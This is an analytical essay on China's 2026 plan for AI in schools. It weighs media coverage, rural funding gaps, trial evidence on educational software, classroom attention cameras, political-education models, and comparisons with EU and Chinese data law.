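Foreign news about Chinese schools often draws on Chinese state media, and foreigners' reporting often becomes more flattering when it is repeated in China. On 21 July the Hungarian news agency MTI described AI systems in Chinese schools, citing Chinese state media. Ancsy (2026) posted the story on the news site Hír.ma under the title *Mesterséges intelligenciával alakítják át az iskolai oktatást Kínában*. Its examples match those in Xinhua's report of the previous evening, including the pupils who made avatars that speak a local dialect. Xinhua had described teachers checking the AI's work before one maths lesson in Beijing, but the Hungarian version states that teachers check it "in every case".

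On the day the Reuters investigation appeared, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国近2亿中小学生进入AI课堂 提出2030年普遍具备AI素养* (2026) summarised it under a headline that quoted "British media" as saying China's AI education far surpasses that of Western countries. Reuters had made that claim about the government's push, not the education itself. The summary was fairer than its headline, keeping the warning about the Funan admissions figures and reporting that the research on learning was mixed. But it left out Chen's remark about implementation and everything about facial recognition and recorded lessons.

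Eleven days later, China's state radio retold part of the same story for Indian readers. CRI's *चीन के स्कूलों में AI की पढ़ाई* (2026) featured the 13-year-old boy Reuters had met at a Beijing private school, who had built more than 200 apps with AI. The broadcaster also asked whether AI would boost children's creativity or take away their habit of thinking for themselves.

We can learn very little from the number of favourable foreigners in Xinhua or People's Daily, because state media choose which visitors to feature and we never hear from those who went home unimpressed. That selection does not make a featured visitor's opinion false.

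### Will AI lessons produce inventors?

The main reply to the contest argument is that teaching AI to everyone need not produce many inventive researchers. Liu Wei is headmaster of the private school where Reuters met the young app builder. The school charges $39,000 a year and has its own AI curriculum, and its pupils program humanoid robots to play football. Yet Liu told Reuters that only a small minority of them would become AI scientists or engineers (*Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, The Business Times, 2026, also carried by other outlets). For the rest, AI is meant to be an everyday tool. The headmaster of an expensive school is unlikely to understate his pupils' prospects, and ordinary schools will probably not produce a larger share of AI scientists and engineers than his does.

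The Brookings author answers that in a country as large as China, even a small share of very talented people is a large number, so what matters is whether the system produces enough of them. That is right, but many of those people would have become engineers without any AI lessons at school. The contest argument holds only if the lessons produce more researchers, or better ones, and China's large population does not show that they do.

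Chinese schooling may also reward the wrong kind of training. Brookings acknowledges the long-standing criticism that it relies on standardised tests and rote learning, but cites DeepSeek as evidence that it can still produce inventive people. The Inquirer columnist, who largely admires China's approach, concedes that some schools teach pupils to operate particular tools and little else. Ningxia and Gansu plan to include AI literacy in school entrance examinations by 2027. This will make schools take the subject seriously, but also give them a strong reason to drill pupils for the exam.

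*China's AI education push* (Stan, 2026) reports a national survey of more than 320,000 pupils in which those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower on creativity than lighter users. The survey cannot establish that AI was the cause, since pupils who were already struggling may turn to it more often. It also provides little evidence about lessons on how AI works, which differ from using a chatbot for homework.

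State media prefer to show the successes. In the Global Times report *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects*, Liang (2026) described seven pupils who presented inventions at a Beijing forum. One invention was meant to help people with a broken arm play racing games. Organisers could probably find seven similarly inventive children in any large country, with or without compulsory AI lessons.

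*Can an Educationally Declining America Compete?* (2026), an analysis of falling school results by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, offers the best-grounded alternative to copying China. It argues that Americans worry about losing to China on AI while neglecting literacy and numeracy, which workers will need if AI destroys their jobs and they have to retrain. In a comparison of younger and older adults across 26 countries, the United States came last for gains in maths. The centre points to Mississippi, where fourth-grade reading scores rose by nine points between 2013 and 2022 after the state trained teachers and changed how they taught reading, though eighth-grade scores have not improved as much. This evidence suggests that a government worried about China might get more for its money from reading lessons, though it is not a case against AI lessons.

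International tests will provide evidence on part of the dispute. PISA, the OECD's comparison of 15-year-olds, will include AI literacy, according to The 74's *America Is About to Be Graded on AI Literacy*, an article by a former state education commissioner who expects the United States to do badly. A high Chinese score would support the claim about a more capable workforce. It would be weak evidence about inventors, because a country can have a high average and few original researchers. The Stimson Center notes that intense preparation for national exams in Asia affects PISA results.

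Finding out whether AI lessons produce more good researchers would mean following pupils for many years. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou began requiring AI education in the 2025–26 school year, according to the Stanford index that 李 cites, while other places started later. If the lessons matter, the share of pupils who go on to do good AI research should rise sooner in the places that started early. Changes are a better measure than totals, because rich cities produced more engineers long before they taught AI. The nine-year-olds who started in 2025 will not finish doctorates until the early 2040s. A quicker test would compare how well similar pupils with and without the lessons solve unfamiliar problems without AI. The ministries have promised a scientific assessment of AI's effects on education, and they could include such a test now, while some schools still have no AI lessons.

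## The view that the plan will not reach the schools that need it most

Poor rural schools will probably be among the last to get proper AI lessons, and some foreign observers doubt that the policy will help them much even then. Lily Ottinger makes the fullest case for this view in a report for ChinaTalk. She published it days before the Ministry of Education posted the plan, so it discusses the 2025 white paper on smart education instead. Officials hope that AI will narrow the gap between urban and rural schools, but Ottinger thinks no software can fix the main causes of that gap.

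Nearly all her points about rural schools also apply to the plan. The Chinese Ministry of Education promotes AI in rural schools and in the central and western regions, partly to spread standard Chinese, but does not specify a sum of money. It wants more "smart terminal devices" without settling who will buy them, and it does not change the rules for university admission. One difference is that a poor county could ignore the white paper, whereas in the plan the ministry tells every locality and school to include AI in its development plans, which makes the shortage of money more serious.

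### Who pays

Local governments bear about 85% of public spending on education, according to ChinaTalk, and the central government supplies the rest mainly through grants. A county with little to tax has less to spend on each pupil even when it devotes a larger share of its budget to schools. Unlike textbooks, AI requires schools to keep paying for subscriptions and technical support. Local officials may also not want to spend more. According to Scott Rozelle, a Stanford professor who studies rural China, children who do well in poor counties almost always leave for university and then work elsewhere, so the county pays for their schooling and gets little back.

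The plan calls for outside contributions through a "diversified input mechanism", but this is unlikely to solve the problem, because companies have most to gain from schools that can pay them. The April 2025 guideline on digital education already contained a "diversified investment mechanism" and an instruction to schools to manage their funds to protect digital spending, according to ChinaTalk's earlier report, *AI Education*. One primary school in Gansu province reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees to meet the basic requirement for a connection, and had no money left for maintenance.

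Ottinger expects that pressure without funding will distort what schools do. Schools might cut substitute teachers and classroom assistants to pay for AI projects, or choose their measures of success after seeing the results. These are predictions, not cases she found. The ministry's November framework slightly reduces the second risk by giving officials twelve indicators of AI literacy, but none of these measures whether rural pupils are catching up in maths or Chinese.

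### What one contract costs

Bengbu, a city in Anhui province, gives an idea of what a full system costs. 格隆匯's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)中標蚌埠智慧學校建設項目 涉資15.86億元* (2019) reported that iFlytek won a ¥1.586 billion contract in December 2019 to build "smart schools" there. The contract covers 875 schools and 400,000 pupils, according to ChinaTalk, so it comes to about ¥1.8 million a school, or ¥3,965 a pupil. Ottinger puts the cost at roughly ¥800 per pupil per year, which implies a term of five years. The news of the award gave no term, and a longer one would lower the annual cost.

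Whether ¥800 is a lot depends on the place. Sanmenxia, an inland city in Henan province, spent ¥10,721 of public money on each primary pupil in 2024, according to its education bureau's *关于2024年全市教育经费执行情况统计公告* (2026). Shanghai's districts spent an average of ¥39,270 per pupil, according to the city education commission's *关于2024年上海市各区教育经费执行统计情况的通告* (2026). The state's basic living allowance for a poor child who does not board at school is ¥750 a year, according to a budget notice from Liaoning province's finance department, *关于下达2024年城乡义务教育补助经费中央直达资金预算指标的通知* (2024).

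| Yearly amount per pupil, 2024 | Yuan | ¥800 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending, average of Shanghai's districts | 39,270 | 2% |
| Public spending, junior secondary, Sanmenxia | 16,338 | 5% |
| Public spending, primary, Sanmenxia | 10,721 | 7% |
| Living allowance for a poor day pupil | 750 | 107% |

Sanmenxia's figures are averages for the whole city and its surrounding counties, so they may overstate spending in the poorest places. Even so, primary spending per pupil there rose by only 0.06% in 2024, or about ¥6. A new bill of ¥800 a pupil would have to come almost entirely out of other spending.

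The cost looks even larger in a village school. Leo He of the Hoover Institution, who did charity work in rural China from 2019 to 2023, told Ottinger about schools where 20 pupils from ten grades sit in one class. A single teacher, probably unqualified, teaches them every subject and earns ¥1,000 to ¥2,000 a month. At Bengbu's price of ¥800 per pupil a year, AI for those 20 children would cost ¥16,000 a year, enough to pay a second teacher at the same wage for eight to sixteen months.

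Bengbu bought an elaborate early system, so its price is not a forecast for the whole country. China had 159.7 million pupils in compulsory schooling in 2024, according to the official statistics in *2024年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025), and giving them all the same system would cost about ¥128 billion a year. Nothing in the plan suggests that the ministries intend to do this. But if they want rural pupils to have the kind of personal software that visitors admire in richer schools, someone has to find a much cheaper way to provide it.

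### Computers, tablets and teachers

Schools are supposed to have one computer for every 15 pupils, and ChinaTalk cites a 2024 literature review that found rural areas 8.5 million computers short. That shortage is larger than the total number of computers rural schools would need to meet the standard. All pupils in compulsory schooling, urban and rural, would need about 10.6 million, and only about half of China's children go to school in rural areas. The review may have used a stricter standard.

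The official standard of one computer for every 15 pupils is a poor guide to what schools need for AI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argued some years ago in *Computers in Chinese schools cannot close the urban-rural divide* that heavy spending on school technology had not produced the intended results. In 2016 China had an average of one school computer for every eight pupils, compared with one for every 1.3 in the OECD. That is better than the standard, but it still leaves seven pupils in eight without a computer at any one time. A school with that ratio can teach a weekly lesson about AI in its computer room, but it doesn't have enough computers to give every child a personal AI tutor in maths.

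Schools could issue tablets, but this has gone badly before. A middle school in Wuhe County, which is part of Bengbu, charged families ¥5,800 for each one, more than the whole Bengbu contract cost per pupil, and its principal lost the job over it. In 2022 the ministry banned schools from forcing families to buy tablets. The ban protects poor parents, but it means the school or the government has to pay. Japan promised every pupil a device before it introduced AI teaching tools, a promise China's ministries have not made.

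In 2018 eight government departments limited electronic devices to 30% of teaching time to protect children's eyesight. Beijing's eight hours of AI lessons a year and Shanghai's 30 fit easily within that limit. The rule would matter for schools such as the one in Funan where pupils learn their core subjects on tablets.

The shortage of good teachers is harder to overcome. The standard primary class has 45 pupils, but ChinaTalk reports that classes of 56 or more are still common, especially in rural areas. It also reports that only 6.8% of Chinese teachers held senior rank in 2023, while 26% of American public school teachers had at least 20 years' experience. The comparison is weak because rank and length of service are different things. Ottinger's point about how counties manage teachers is more convincing. Under a recent system, teachers belong to a county pool on three-year contracts and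 must accept transfers. Teachers who expect to move have little reason to spend time working out how AI could help their current school.

Large classes can also be a reason to use AI, since a teacher with 56 pupils needs more help with marking than a teacher with 20. Ottinger accepts that rural teachers benefit from marking with DeepSeek, but she doubts whether this lets their pupils catch up with children in the cities, who are getting much more.

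The primary school in Suzhou that Thomas Hatch visited in December 2025, one of the best in China, gives an idea of how much more some schools can do with technology. It uses software to track how fluently children read aloud. In art, pupils turn their designs into three-dimensional images to see, for example, whether a chair would hold someone's weight. Teachers there were also debating whether AI would make children lazy. He's village teacher has neither the time nor the colleagues for such a discussion.

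### Why better lessons may not bring more university places

Ottinger argues that AI might not get more rural children into university even if it taught them well. The reasons are the gaokao, the national entrance examination that decides who gets a university place, and the hukou, the household registration that ties schooling and other public services to a person's registered home. Rural parents can work in a city but generally cannot send their children to school there, so many children stay behind with grandparents.

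Universities also keep some of their places for local candidates, and most universities are in cities. According to ChinaTalk, 85% of Shanghai's gaokao candidates got into a four-year university in 2025, compared with 32% in Anhui. About 65% of China's children have two parents with rural registration, but fewer than 5% of students at elite universities come from such families.

If AI raised the score of every candidate in Anhui by 20 points, the score needed for a place would also rise, and the same 32 in every 100 would get in. If only rural pupils improved, some would overtake pupils from Anhui's towns, but the province would still have 32 places for every 100 candidates, because the plan doesn't add places or change how they are shared out.

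Some children fall behind long before the exam. Ottinger cites a survey of 760 rural children under three, in which 82% were behind in at least one area of development and fewer than a third had parents or other relatives who read to them. She also writes that roughly 40% of middle school graduates in 2022 did not go on to any kind of high school. That is hard to reconcile with the official upper secondary enrolment rate, which was 92% in 2024. The official rate can be too high because it counts pupils of any age, but it is unlikely to be that far off. Her figure may instead be the share of graduates who went to vocational schools.

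The argument about university places is sound, but it concerns only one purpose of schooling. A girl who learns more maths is better off even if she never goes to university. The objection is stronger against officials who present AI as a route to social mobility than against those who simply want rural children to learn more.

### A cheaper way to reach the villages

The plan does address the problem of cost. Its state-built models, pooled computing power and national platform could spare each county from buying a system like Bengbu's. The Chinese Ministry of Education also wants a national centre to supply shared building blocks for software, such as maps of what pupils should know. If all this works, a village school would pay little or nothing for the software itself.

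A school using a free national model would still need devices, a connection, repairs and a teacher with time to use them. Bengbu's published price of ¥800 does not separate these from software, so it does not show how much a free model would save. It is also uncertain how many schools the model would reach. In the white paper, the ministry described a project in which university staff and students used the national platform to teach more than 60,000 pupils at 252 rural schools. By comparison, China has 52,200 small teaching points for primary pupils alone.

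A reader who commented on Ottinger's report at ChinaTalk thought she had missed the main story. The reader argued that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, is free and almost unlimited, so a child in a mountain village in Hunan has the same tutor as one in a big city. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) partly supports this. It studied a county in central China where income per head is below $6,000 and classes have 50 to 60 pupils. About 80% of its secondary pupils were using generative AI by June 2025, well before the plan, though the survey missed about a tenth of the county's pupils, mostly in remote villages. This access has not closed the gap, and exam scores fell among the pupils who took up AI.

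The best argument for trying technology is the poor record of the alternatives. According to *EdTech for Equity in China*, a paper from Stanford's centre on China's economy, the conventional remedies of moving pupils to better urban schools, attracting good teachers to poor rural schools and training the teachers already there have been largely unsuccessful. Critics who would rather spend the money on teachers have to explain why that would work better now than it has before.

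### What the rural trials found

Ottinger's historical example is less damaging to the plan than she thinks. In the early 2000s, she writes, central and local governments spent nearly ¥2 billion on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet equipment for rural pilot schools. They left training and upkeep to the schools, and the equipment often fell into disuse once officials had met their targets.

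From 2004 to 2007 the government installed the same kinds of equipment for more than 100 million rural pupils, at a cost of ¥11.1 billion. Some of the country's best teachers recorded lessons in Beijing. Rural schools received them by satellite or on disc and played them with a local teacher in the room. Counties joined in different years. *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2020) uses those differences in timing to compare, across counties, people young enough to have had the lessons in middle school with people slightly too old.

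Seven to ten years later, the younger group had 0.85 more years of schooling, and their maths scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher, enough to move a middling pupil past about seven more out of every hundred. By these estimates, the programme closed about a fifth of the gap in schooling between town and country. Administrators also reported that nearly all schools used the equipment for at least five hours a week, though they had a strong incentive to say it was in use.

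The finding that people who had the lessons earned 59% more than others from the same county is hard to believe, because that is an enormous return on recorded lectures. Another reform that reached the same children in the same years could explain part of it. Even if the true effects were a fraction of the estimates, the programme would look like good value, because it cost about ¥111 a pupil, roughly a thirty-sixth of Bengbu's price before allowing for inflation. Most of the extra earnings came without a change of occupation or a move, so rural pupils may gain from better teaching even when the number of university places stays the same.

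Bianchi and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the good teachers on the recordings, not to the computers. The local teacher also mattered, because they kept the class on task. *Who Changed the Destiny of Rural Students, and How?* (2024), a study of live-streamed lessons in rural China, similarly found that local teachers were crucial to better results. This partly supports Ottinger, because a village school without a capable adult in the classroom will struggle to use even a free lesson.

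Trials of practice software have mostly found modest gains. *Generalizable Evidence that Computer Assisted Learning Improves Student Learning*, a review of 18 studies in China, found an average gain of 0.13 standard deviations. Software used on top of normal lessons did well, as did remote teaching. In *Persistence of learning gains from computer assisted learning*, a trial with 2,741 boarders at 72 rural schools, maths scores rose by about 0.25 standard deviations after a year and a half. Pupils can also gain when they share a computer, which is useful for schools that have too few. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, reports a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in maths from a programme that paired pupils at computers. Pairing strong pupils with weak ones helped both.

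But pupils in many of these trials also spent more time on maths than the children they were compared with. Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the software from that of the extra time. They randomly assigned classes, with 4,024 boarders at 130 schools in nine poor counties of Shaanxi province, to 40 minutes of maths software on Sunday afternoons, the same time on the same material in paper workbooks, or nothing extra. After most of a school year, the software had not raised test scores overall. Boys gained 0.10 standard deviations compared with those who got nothing extra, but there was no good evidence that the software helped them more than the workbooks did.

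That software gave every pupil the same exercises for the week. The plan proposes more sophisticated software, and *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a similar approach. The researchers assigned 8,647 rural primary pupils in 315 classes, again at random, to software that used AI to adapt to each child, to ordinary software, or to other educational activities. The AI software did not significantly improve achievement, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but trivial gains. It did no better for weak pupils than for strong ones, and for those in the middle it may have been worse than the ordinary software.

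This is the most relevant evidence on what the plan promises rural children, and it is discouraging. It concerns one program, and a chatbot that can explain a mistake might do better. Still, recorded lessons from excellent teachers are cheaper than software that adapts to each pupil, and the evidence for them is better. A county that cannot afford a system like Bengbu's may therefore be missing less than one would expect from the system's price.

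### Money and machines since April

Some of the spending since the plan came out has been in places that could already afford it. In May 2026 a Shanghai teacher training institute, 上海市教师教育学院, invited bids worth up to ¥17 million for digital teaching services. One tender is weak evidence of national spending, and Shanghai might have bought the services without the plan. Reuters counted $31 million of purchases nationwide, which would cover Bengbu's pupils for less than a year at the price in the 2019 contract. The true national total is probably much higher.

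AI has reached some rural schools, such as the one in Funan. iFLYTEK's *AI-Empowered Rural Education* (2026) describes eight years of AI teaching at a primary school in Jinzhai, a remote county in Anhui. The company's account shows that such a system can last when the supplier stays closely involved. However, the project is a showcase for iFLYTEK, and few villages can expect the same attention.

Outsiders may struggle to learn how the rest are doing. Every academic Ottinger interviewed complained that fieldwork in rural schools had become very hard, and the only teacher willing to talk to her worked at a prestigious international school. The lack of access weakens her case as well as the government's, because her account of village classrooms relies heavily on people such as He, whose work there ended in 2023.

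At least one new trial should help test this view. Chen (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, registered an experiment in which ninth-graders at eight rural schools used Doubao for two hours each evening before their high school entrance exam, while their classmates studied as usual. The July registration gives no results, but it records that 880 pupils agreed to take part and only 410 could have the AI sessions, because the budget did not cover more tablets.

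## The view that the plan extends monitoring and political instruction

Lily Ottinger doubts that AI will do much for poor rural schools, and she is also uneasy about how it will affect pupils in the schools it does reach. Other foreign critics share her unease and object to cameras that judge whether students are paying attention, the collection of students' personal data, and software that teaches "correct" values. Critics and defenders can both quote the April plan accurately because they quote different clauses. The plan orders new software for political education and provides for digital records of students, but it does not mention measuring attention.

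### The monitoring clauses

Other measures in the plan make the student records and profiles look more ambitious than they do on their own, when they could be little more than a list of the maths topics a child has not mastered. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners want to "explore" evaluating pupils across moral, intellectual, physical, aesthetic and labour education, and moral education in Chinese schools includes politics. They also want a data network that crosses departments, regions and platforms, with updates from sources such as "terminal devices". The plan neither includes pupils' records in this network nor excludes them.

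Measure 7 covers the analysis of teaching behaviour, and measure 8 covers the campus safety warnings. The warnings would rely on "massive multimodal monitoring data", which presumably means video, sound and sensor readings. The translators note that the Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security. The clause could therefore cover a fire, an intruder or a student protest.

CSET's phrase "classroom surveillance of teachers and students" is slightly broader than these measures, neither of which orders schools to watch how individual pupils behave in lessons. Pupils may still be watched in practice, because software that measures how a class responds to its teacher has to record the class. The plan does not forbid attention or emotion scoring.

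The ministry's 2025 white paper was broader than the April plan. ChinaTalk translates one passage as a call to "comprehensively monitor" students' learning, practical activities and daily lives to build profiles. The Chinese verb, 掌握, is closer to "get a grasp of", which sounds less sinister but would require just as much data. The April plan keeps the profiles but drops the reference to daily lives.

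### Political teaching and language

The ministries are much more direct about ideological and political education. They want large models and more applications for it, and "immersive" teaching that is "available at all times". The subject also comes first in the list of fields for which the state will organise national collections of text and other data.

Most Chinese policy documents refer to Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's leadership near the beginning and end, as this plan does, so these references are weak evidence of a new policy. The models are better evidence because building them takes work.

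Measure 10 would strengthen the "value alignment" of the state's education models. AI researchers use this term for making a system act as people intend. In China it also has a political meaning, since rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese chatbots already refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, so the clause may change their answers less than a foreign reader would expect.

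A chatbot that teaches politics to each child separately would be new. A textbook gives every pupil the same passage, but a chatbot can answer each child's doubts and record who had them. The plan mentions both the political models and the student records in measure 6 but does not connect them. The ministries did not include a rule to keep the two apart, though such a rule would remove one of the most serious objections to the plan.

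It is unclear whether such software would persuade anyone, though there is some evidence that teaching materials can affect students' political views. When China introduced new politics textbooks province by province in the 2000s, the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues used the differences in timing to compare students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new books had more favourable views of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. The study examined the effect of textbooks on students at one elite university, so it cannot show how well a chatbot would work, and teenagers may find a political chatbot as dull as a political lesson.

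The plan's use of AI to promote standard Chinese in rural and western schools will suit some children better than others. Children who speak a Chinese dialect at home have good reason to practise the language of most textbooks and exams. But the western regions include Tibet and Xinjiang, where many children grow up speaking Tibetan or Uyghur. The plan does not mention software in those languages, so a Tibetan child may just get another lesson without any Tibetan.

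### Who objects abroad

Much of the foreign criticism is not about the plan. ChinaTalk's report predates the plan and draws partly on a white paper from the technology company Alibaba Cloud. Most of the later stories, from November 2026, concern cameras at one university.

Ottinger objects mainly on grounds of privacy and pressure on children. She cites a 2024 report in a ministry-supervised journal that at least 63% of primary and secondary pupils had received spam calls because of data leaks. Schools also press parents to sign agreements giving the school wide powers over pupils' data, and she asks what will happen if administrators decide to sell it. She also worries about software that determines which pupils need psychological help, because schools could take a child out of class and question them about their feelings just to meet an administrator's target.

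Her report mentions indoctrination only in a footnote. The footnote describes an official guide for teachers, published in November 2025, as full of ways to use AI to instil "correct morals", such as software that sends pupils suitable moral stories and news.

*Translations* (2026), from China Digital Times, an American site that archives and translates Chinese writing, raises the issue of speech control. It reports that the system at Nanjing University can flag "sensitive words" in classroom discussion. It also translates the Chinese blogger Ye Kefei, who thinks such systems will add to the pressure on students in an already very competitive environment and teach them to perform for the algorithm.

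Other foreign outlets focused on the cameras. The Swiss journalist Kotas (2026) reported the students' anger in *So werden an dieser chinesischen Uni Studierende überwacht*. In Russia, Life.ru, which receives money from the country's digital ministry, referred to Big Brother in its headline, *Большой брат следит за зачёткой* (2026). These stories describe one university's purchase, not the national plan.

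### Cameras that score attention

Chinese schools were trying such cameras long before the plan. *Facial-recognition technology used to monitor student engagement in Chinese school*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a middle school that in 2018 adopted face recognition software that gave the teacher a real-time score for pupils' attentiveness. The vice principal said it would improve interaction between teachers and pupils. Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) was part of a two-part series on the subject. In September 2019 an education ministry official said the government would restrict face recognition in schools.

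Nanjing University refitted 113 classrooms over the summer of 2026 under a contract worth more than ¥31.5 million, or about ¥280,000 a room. According to The Paper's *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (2026), the tender specified face recognition and a "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised. Some students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. One teacher warned a class that attendance data would affect their marks and that they could even lose their exam result. A screenshot that spread online showed 159 students expected, 95 counted, and a heads-up rate of 92.63%.

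Nanjing University's *关于智慧教室系统有关情况的说明* (2026) denied that its smart classroom system has any link to marks. The university said the system does not collect faces "without authorisation" and no longer counts raised heads. It also said the screenshot came from an online inspection at its Suzhou campus in May. The university did not say who could authorise face recognition, and "no longer" suggests that the system used to count heads. The statement does not mention sensitive words, which would matter more for academic freedom.

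Other universities have similar systems. 何涛 (2026), in *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, names Jiangnan, Heilongjiang, Wenzhou and Northeast Forestry universities, and China Newsweek's *“只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头”* (2026) adds two more, in Shenyang and Ningxia. These six are a small share of China's roughly 3,000 universities and colleges, though lists in news articles are bound to be incomplete.

Guangming Daily's *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (2026) gives the best account of how far the practice has spread. Gao Ming, a researcher at Liaoning University, told the newspaper that it had gone beyond a few trials but was far from widespread. Xu Gaoming of Changzhou University said a considerable number of universities had installed cameras capable of it, but most had no rules on who may use the data or how. A third academic said some universities had bought a system because others had, and did not use it regularly.

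The evidence on primary and secondary schools is thinner, and Ottinger judged that their equipment "hasn't yet reached panopticon levels". Alibaba Cloud's white paper praised a primary school in Wuhan where AI assessed more than 800 pupils and identified three as having serious psychological problems. Ottinger found that the pupils seem to stand in front of a machine now and then rather than being monitored constantly, and she suspected that the ministry's account was publicity for the university that owns it. The white paper also described cameras at a Chengdu primary school that rate pupils' attention from their expressions, but she could find no other source for this.

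The cameras are also not very accurate. Guangming Daily cites a review of 104 studies in which face and behaviour recognition produced average false detection rates of up to 41.5% in real classrooms, which are crowded and have changing light. One university's test found that about 12% of heads-up judgements were wrong, mostly because the software misclassified students taking notes as inattentive.

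Better software would still measure only whether students' heads are up. 刘虹 (2026) points out in *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？* that a teacher knows whether the class is supposed to be reading. A percentage does not include that information. Students also adapt to being monitored. Gao said teachers tell them to look up when the inspectors come. One university claimed that attention rose 14% after it installed its system, but this may only mean that more students had learned to face the front.

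Some of the university systems also monitor teachers, raising an alert when one arrives late or answers the phone. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that more than 20 schools in one Chengdu district use "digital portraits" of their teachers. The schools say the portraits provide advice on training, and the ministry's 2025 guide bars schools from using AI output directly as a judgment of anyone.

None of this shows that the plan has put more cameras in classrooms. Nanjing University did not cite the plan. Nanjing Normal University, a separate institution, cited it as a reason for AI marking and analysis of students' learning, according to a promotional article, 紫牛新闻's *AI赋能教务运行管理全链条* (2026). Tenders in which ordinary schools cite the plan and request attention scores would be much better evidence for the critics.

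Some of the sharpest criticism of the cameras has come from China's official press. 毛莉 (2026), in *建智慧教室要把“智慧”用对地方*, complained that technology had turned from an assistant into an examiner. The article appeared in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the science ministry, which helped write the plan. The university stopped measuring the heads-up rate within days of the uproar. Public pressure at home is a much weaker check on political software, because Chinese journalists are not free to ridicule the Party's doctrine as they can a heads-up rate.

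### The case for collecting the data

A teacher with 50 pupils cannot remember what each of them got wrong two months ago. Software that chooses exercises to suit a child needs a record of that child's answers, so anyone who rejects all student profiles must also give up personalised software. At Nanjing Normal University, for example, a system collects each student's mistakes into a personal file for revision, and teachers have the final say on marks. Personalising exercises is a good reason to record students' answers to maths questions, but not their faces.

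Safety alerts can also be worth having. Xinhua reported in June that a primary school in Shenyang uses heart-rate monitors in physical education lessons to warn of possible danger. Such a monitor can protect a child without collecting any information about the child's opinions or friendships, and the school does not need to keep the readings for years.

Lesson analysis can help teachers who want it. East China Normal University's *ICI Project Update║AI-Empowered Teaching* (2025) describes an event on AI classroom observation at a Ningbo primary school and presents the technology as a way to improve teaching. A recording that only the teacher sees is much like a visit from a trusted colleague, but it becomes an inspection when the head teacher sees it too. The plan does not specify who will see the recordings.

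Defenders can also point out that Western school software collects a lot of data. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reviewed educational products that governments around the world had endorsed during the pandemic, and reported that 89% of them put children's rights at risk or infringed them. Many American schools pay companies to scan pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, and Estonia has Clanbeat. The comparison is a fair answer to foreigners who think only China has the problem, but it offers little reassurance to Chinese parents.

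### What European law would forbid

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses a pupil's mood from the words of an essay.

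The European Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception is meant for treatment, not for monitoring general wellbeing, so a European school probably could not screen all its pupils' faces for anxiety. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. The guidelines also treat using emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention as a breach.

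A count of raised heads alone is harder to classify. The Act does not treat detecting an obvious gesture or movement as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Nanjing University could have argued that it was only measuring posture, but that argument would be weak if the university then presented the figure as a measure of interest.

| Use of AI | In China's plan? | Position under the EU's AI Act |
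|---|---|---|
| Inferring attention or mood from faces | Not mentioned | Banned in schools, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Profiles that choose a pupil's next lessons | Yes | Legal; high-risk if the software evaluates learning to steer it |
| AI invigilation of exams | Yes | Legal but high-risk; no inferring of emotions |
| Analysis of teachers' behaviour | Yes | Legal but high-risk if used to evaluate them; no inferring of emotions |
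| Campus safety warnings | Yes | Mostly legal; strict rules for identifying people by their faces |
| Models for political education | Yes | No specific rule |

Europe could therefore permit most of what the Chinese ministries ordered. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for uses such as these would end by December 2027 at the latest.

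The EU's general data protection law also limits what schools can do. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor after one of its schools used face recognition to take attendance in a three-week trial with 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held it invalid because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse. The same reasoning would raise problems for many Chinese schools and a few European ones.

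### China's rules on children's data

China has binding privacy law, although ChinaTalk describes the country's national privacy rules as non-mandatory recommendations. That description is accurate for the two technical standards it discusses. But the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes all data on children under 14 as sensitive and requires the consent of a parent or guardian. The age limit is close to those in Europe, where children can consent to online services themselves from an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. In China, facial data is sensitive at any age. Separate rules in force since June 2025 bar organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work.

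Since January 2024, organisations that handle the data of anyone under 18 have also had to audit their compliance every year. On paper, a Chinese primary school therefore cannot simply film its pupils' faces and build profiles from them. But China has no general ban on inferring pupils' emotions, which Europe forbids, so a signed consent form may be enough to permit it. The law also lets organisations process data without consent when they need to do so to carry out a legal duty, and a public school could try to rely on that.

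The more detailed rules for schools are weak. A 2025 standard on student data, JY/T 0643, recommends that guardians be able to withdraw consent and have data deleted. It sets no limit on how long a school may keep the data, and it recommends a security policy without requiring any specific protection, such as encryption. Beijing Youth Daily complained in *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026) that there are still no clear rules on who may collect and use classroom data or how long they may keep it. The ministries could answer much of this criticism by including such rules in the standards the plan promises.

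Better data rules would not resolve the objection to political teaching, because a chatbot that collected no personal data could still teach children the Party's doctrine. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case about sex education in Denmark, that a state may not pursue indoctrination that fails to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions. Chinese parents have no comparable right and could not withdraw their children from the lesson.

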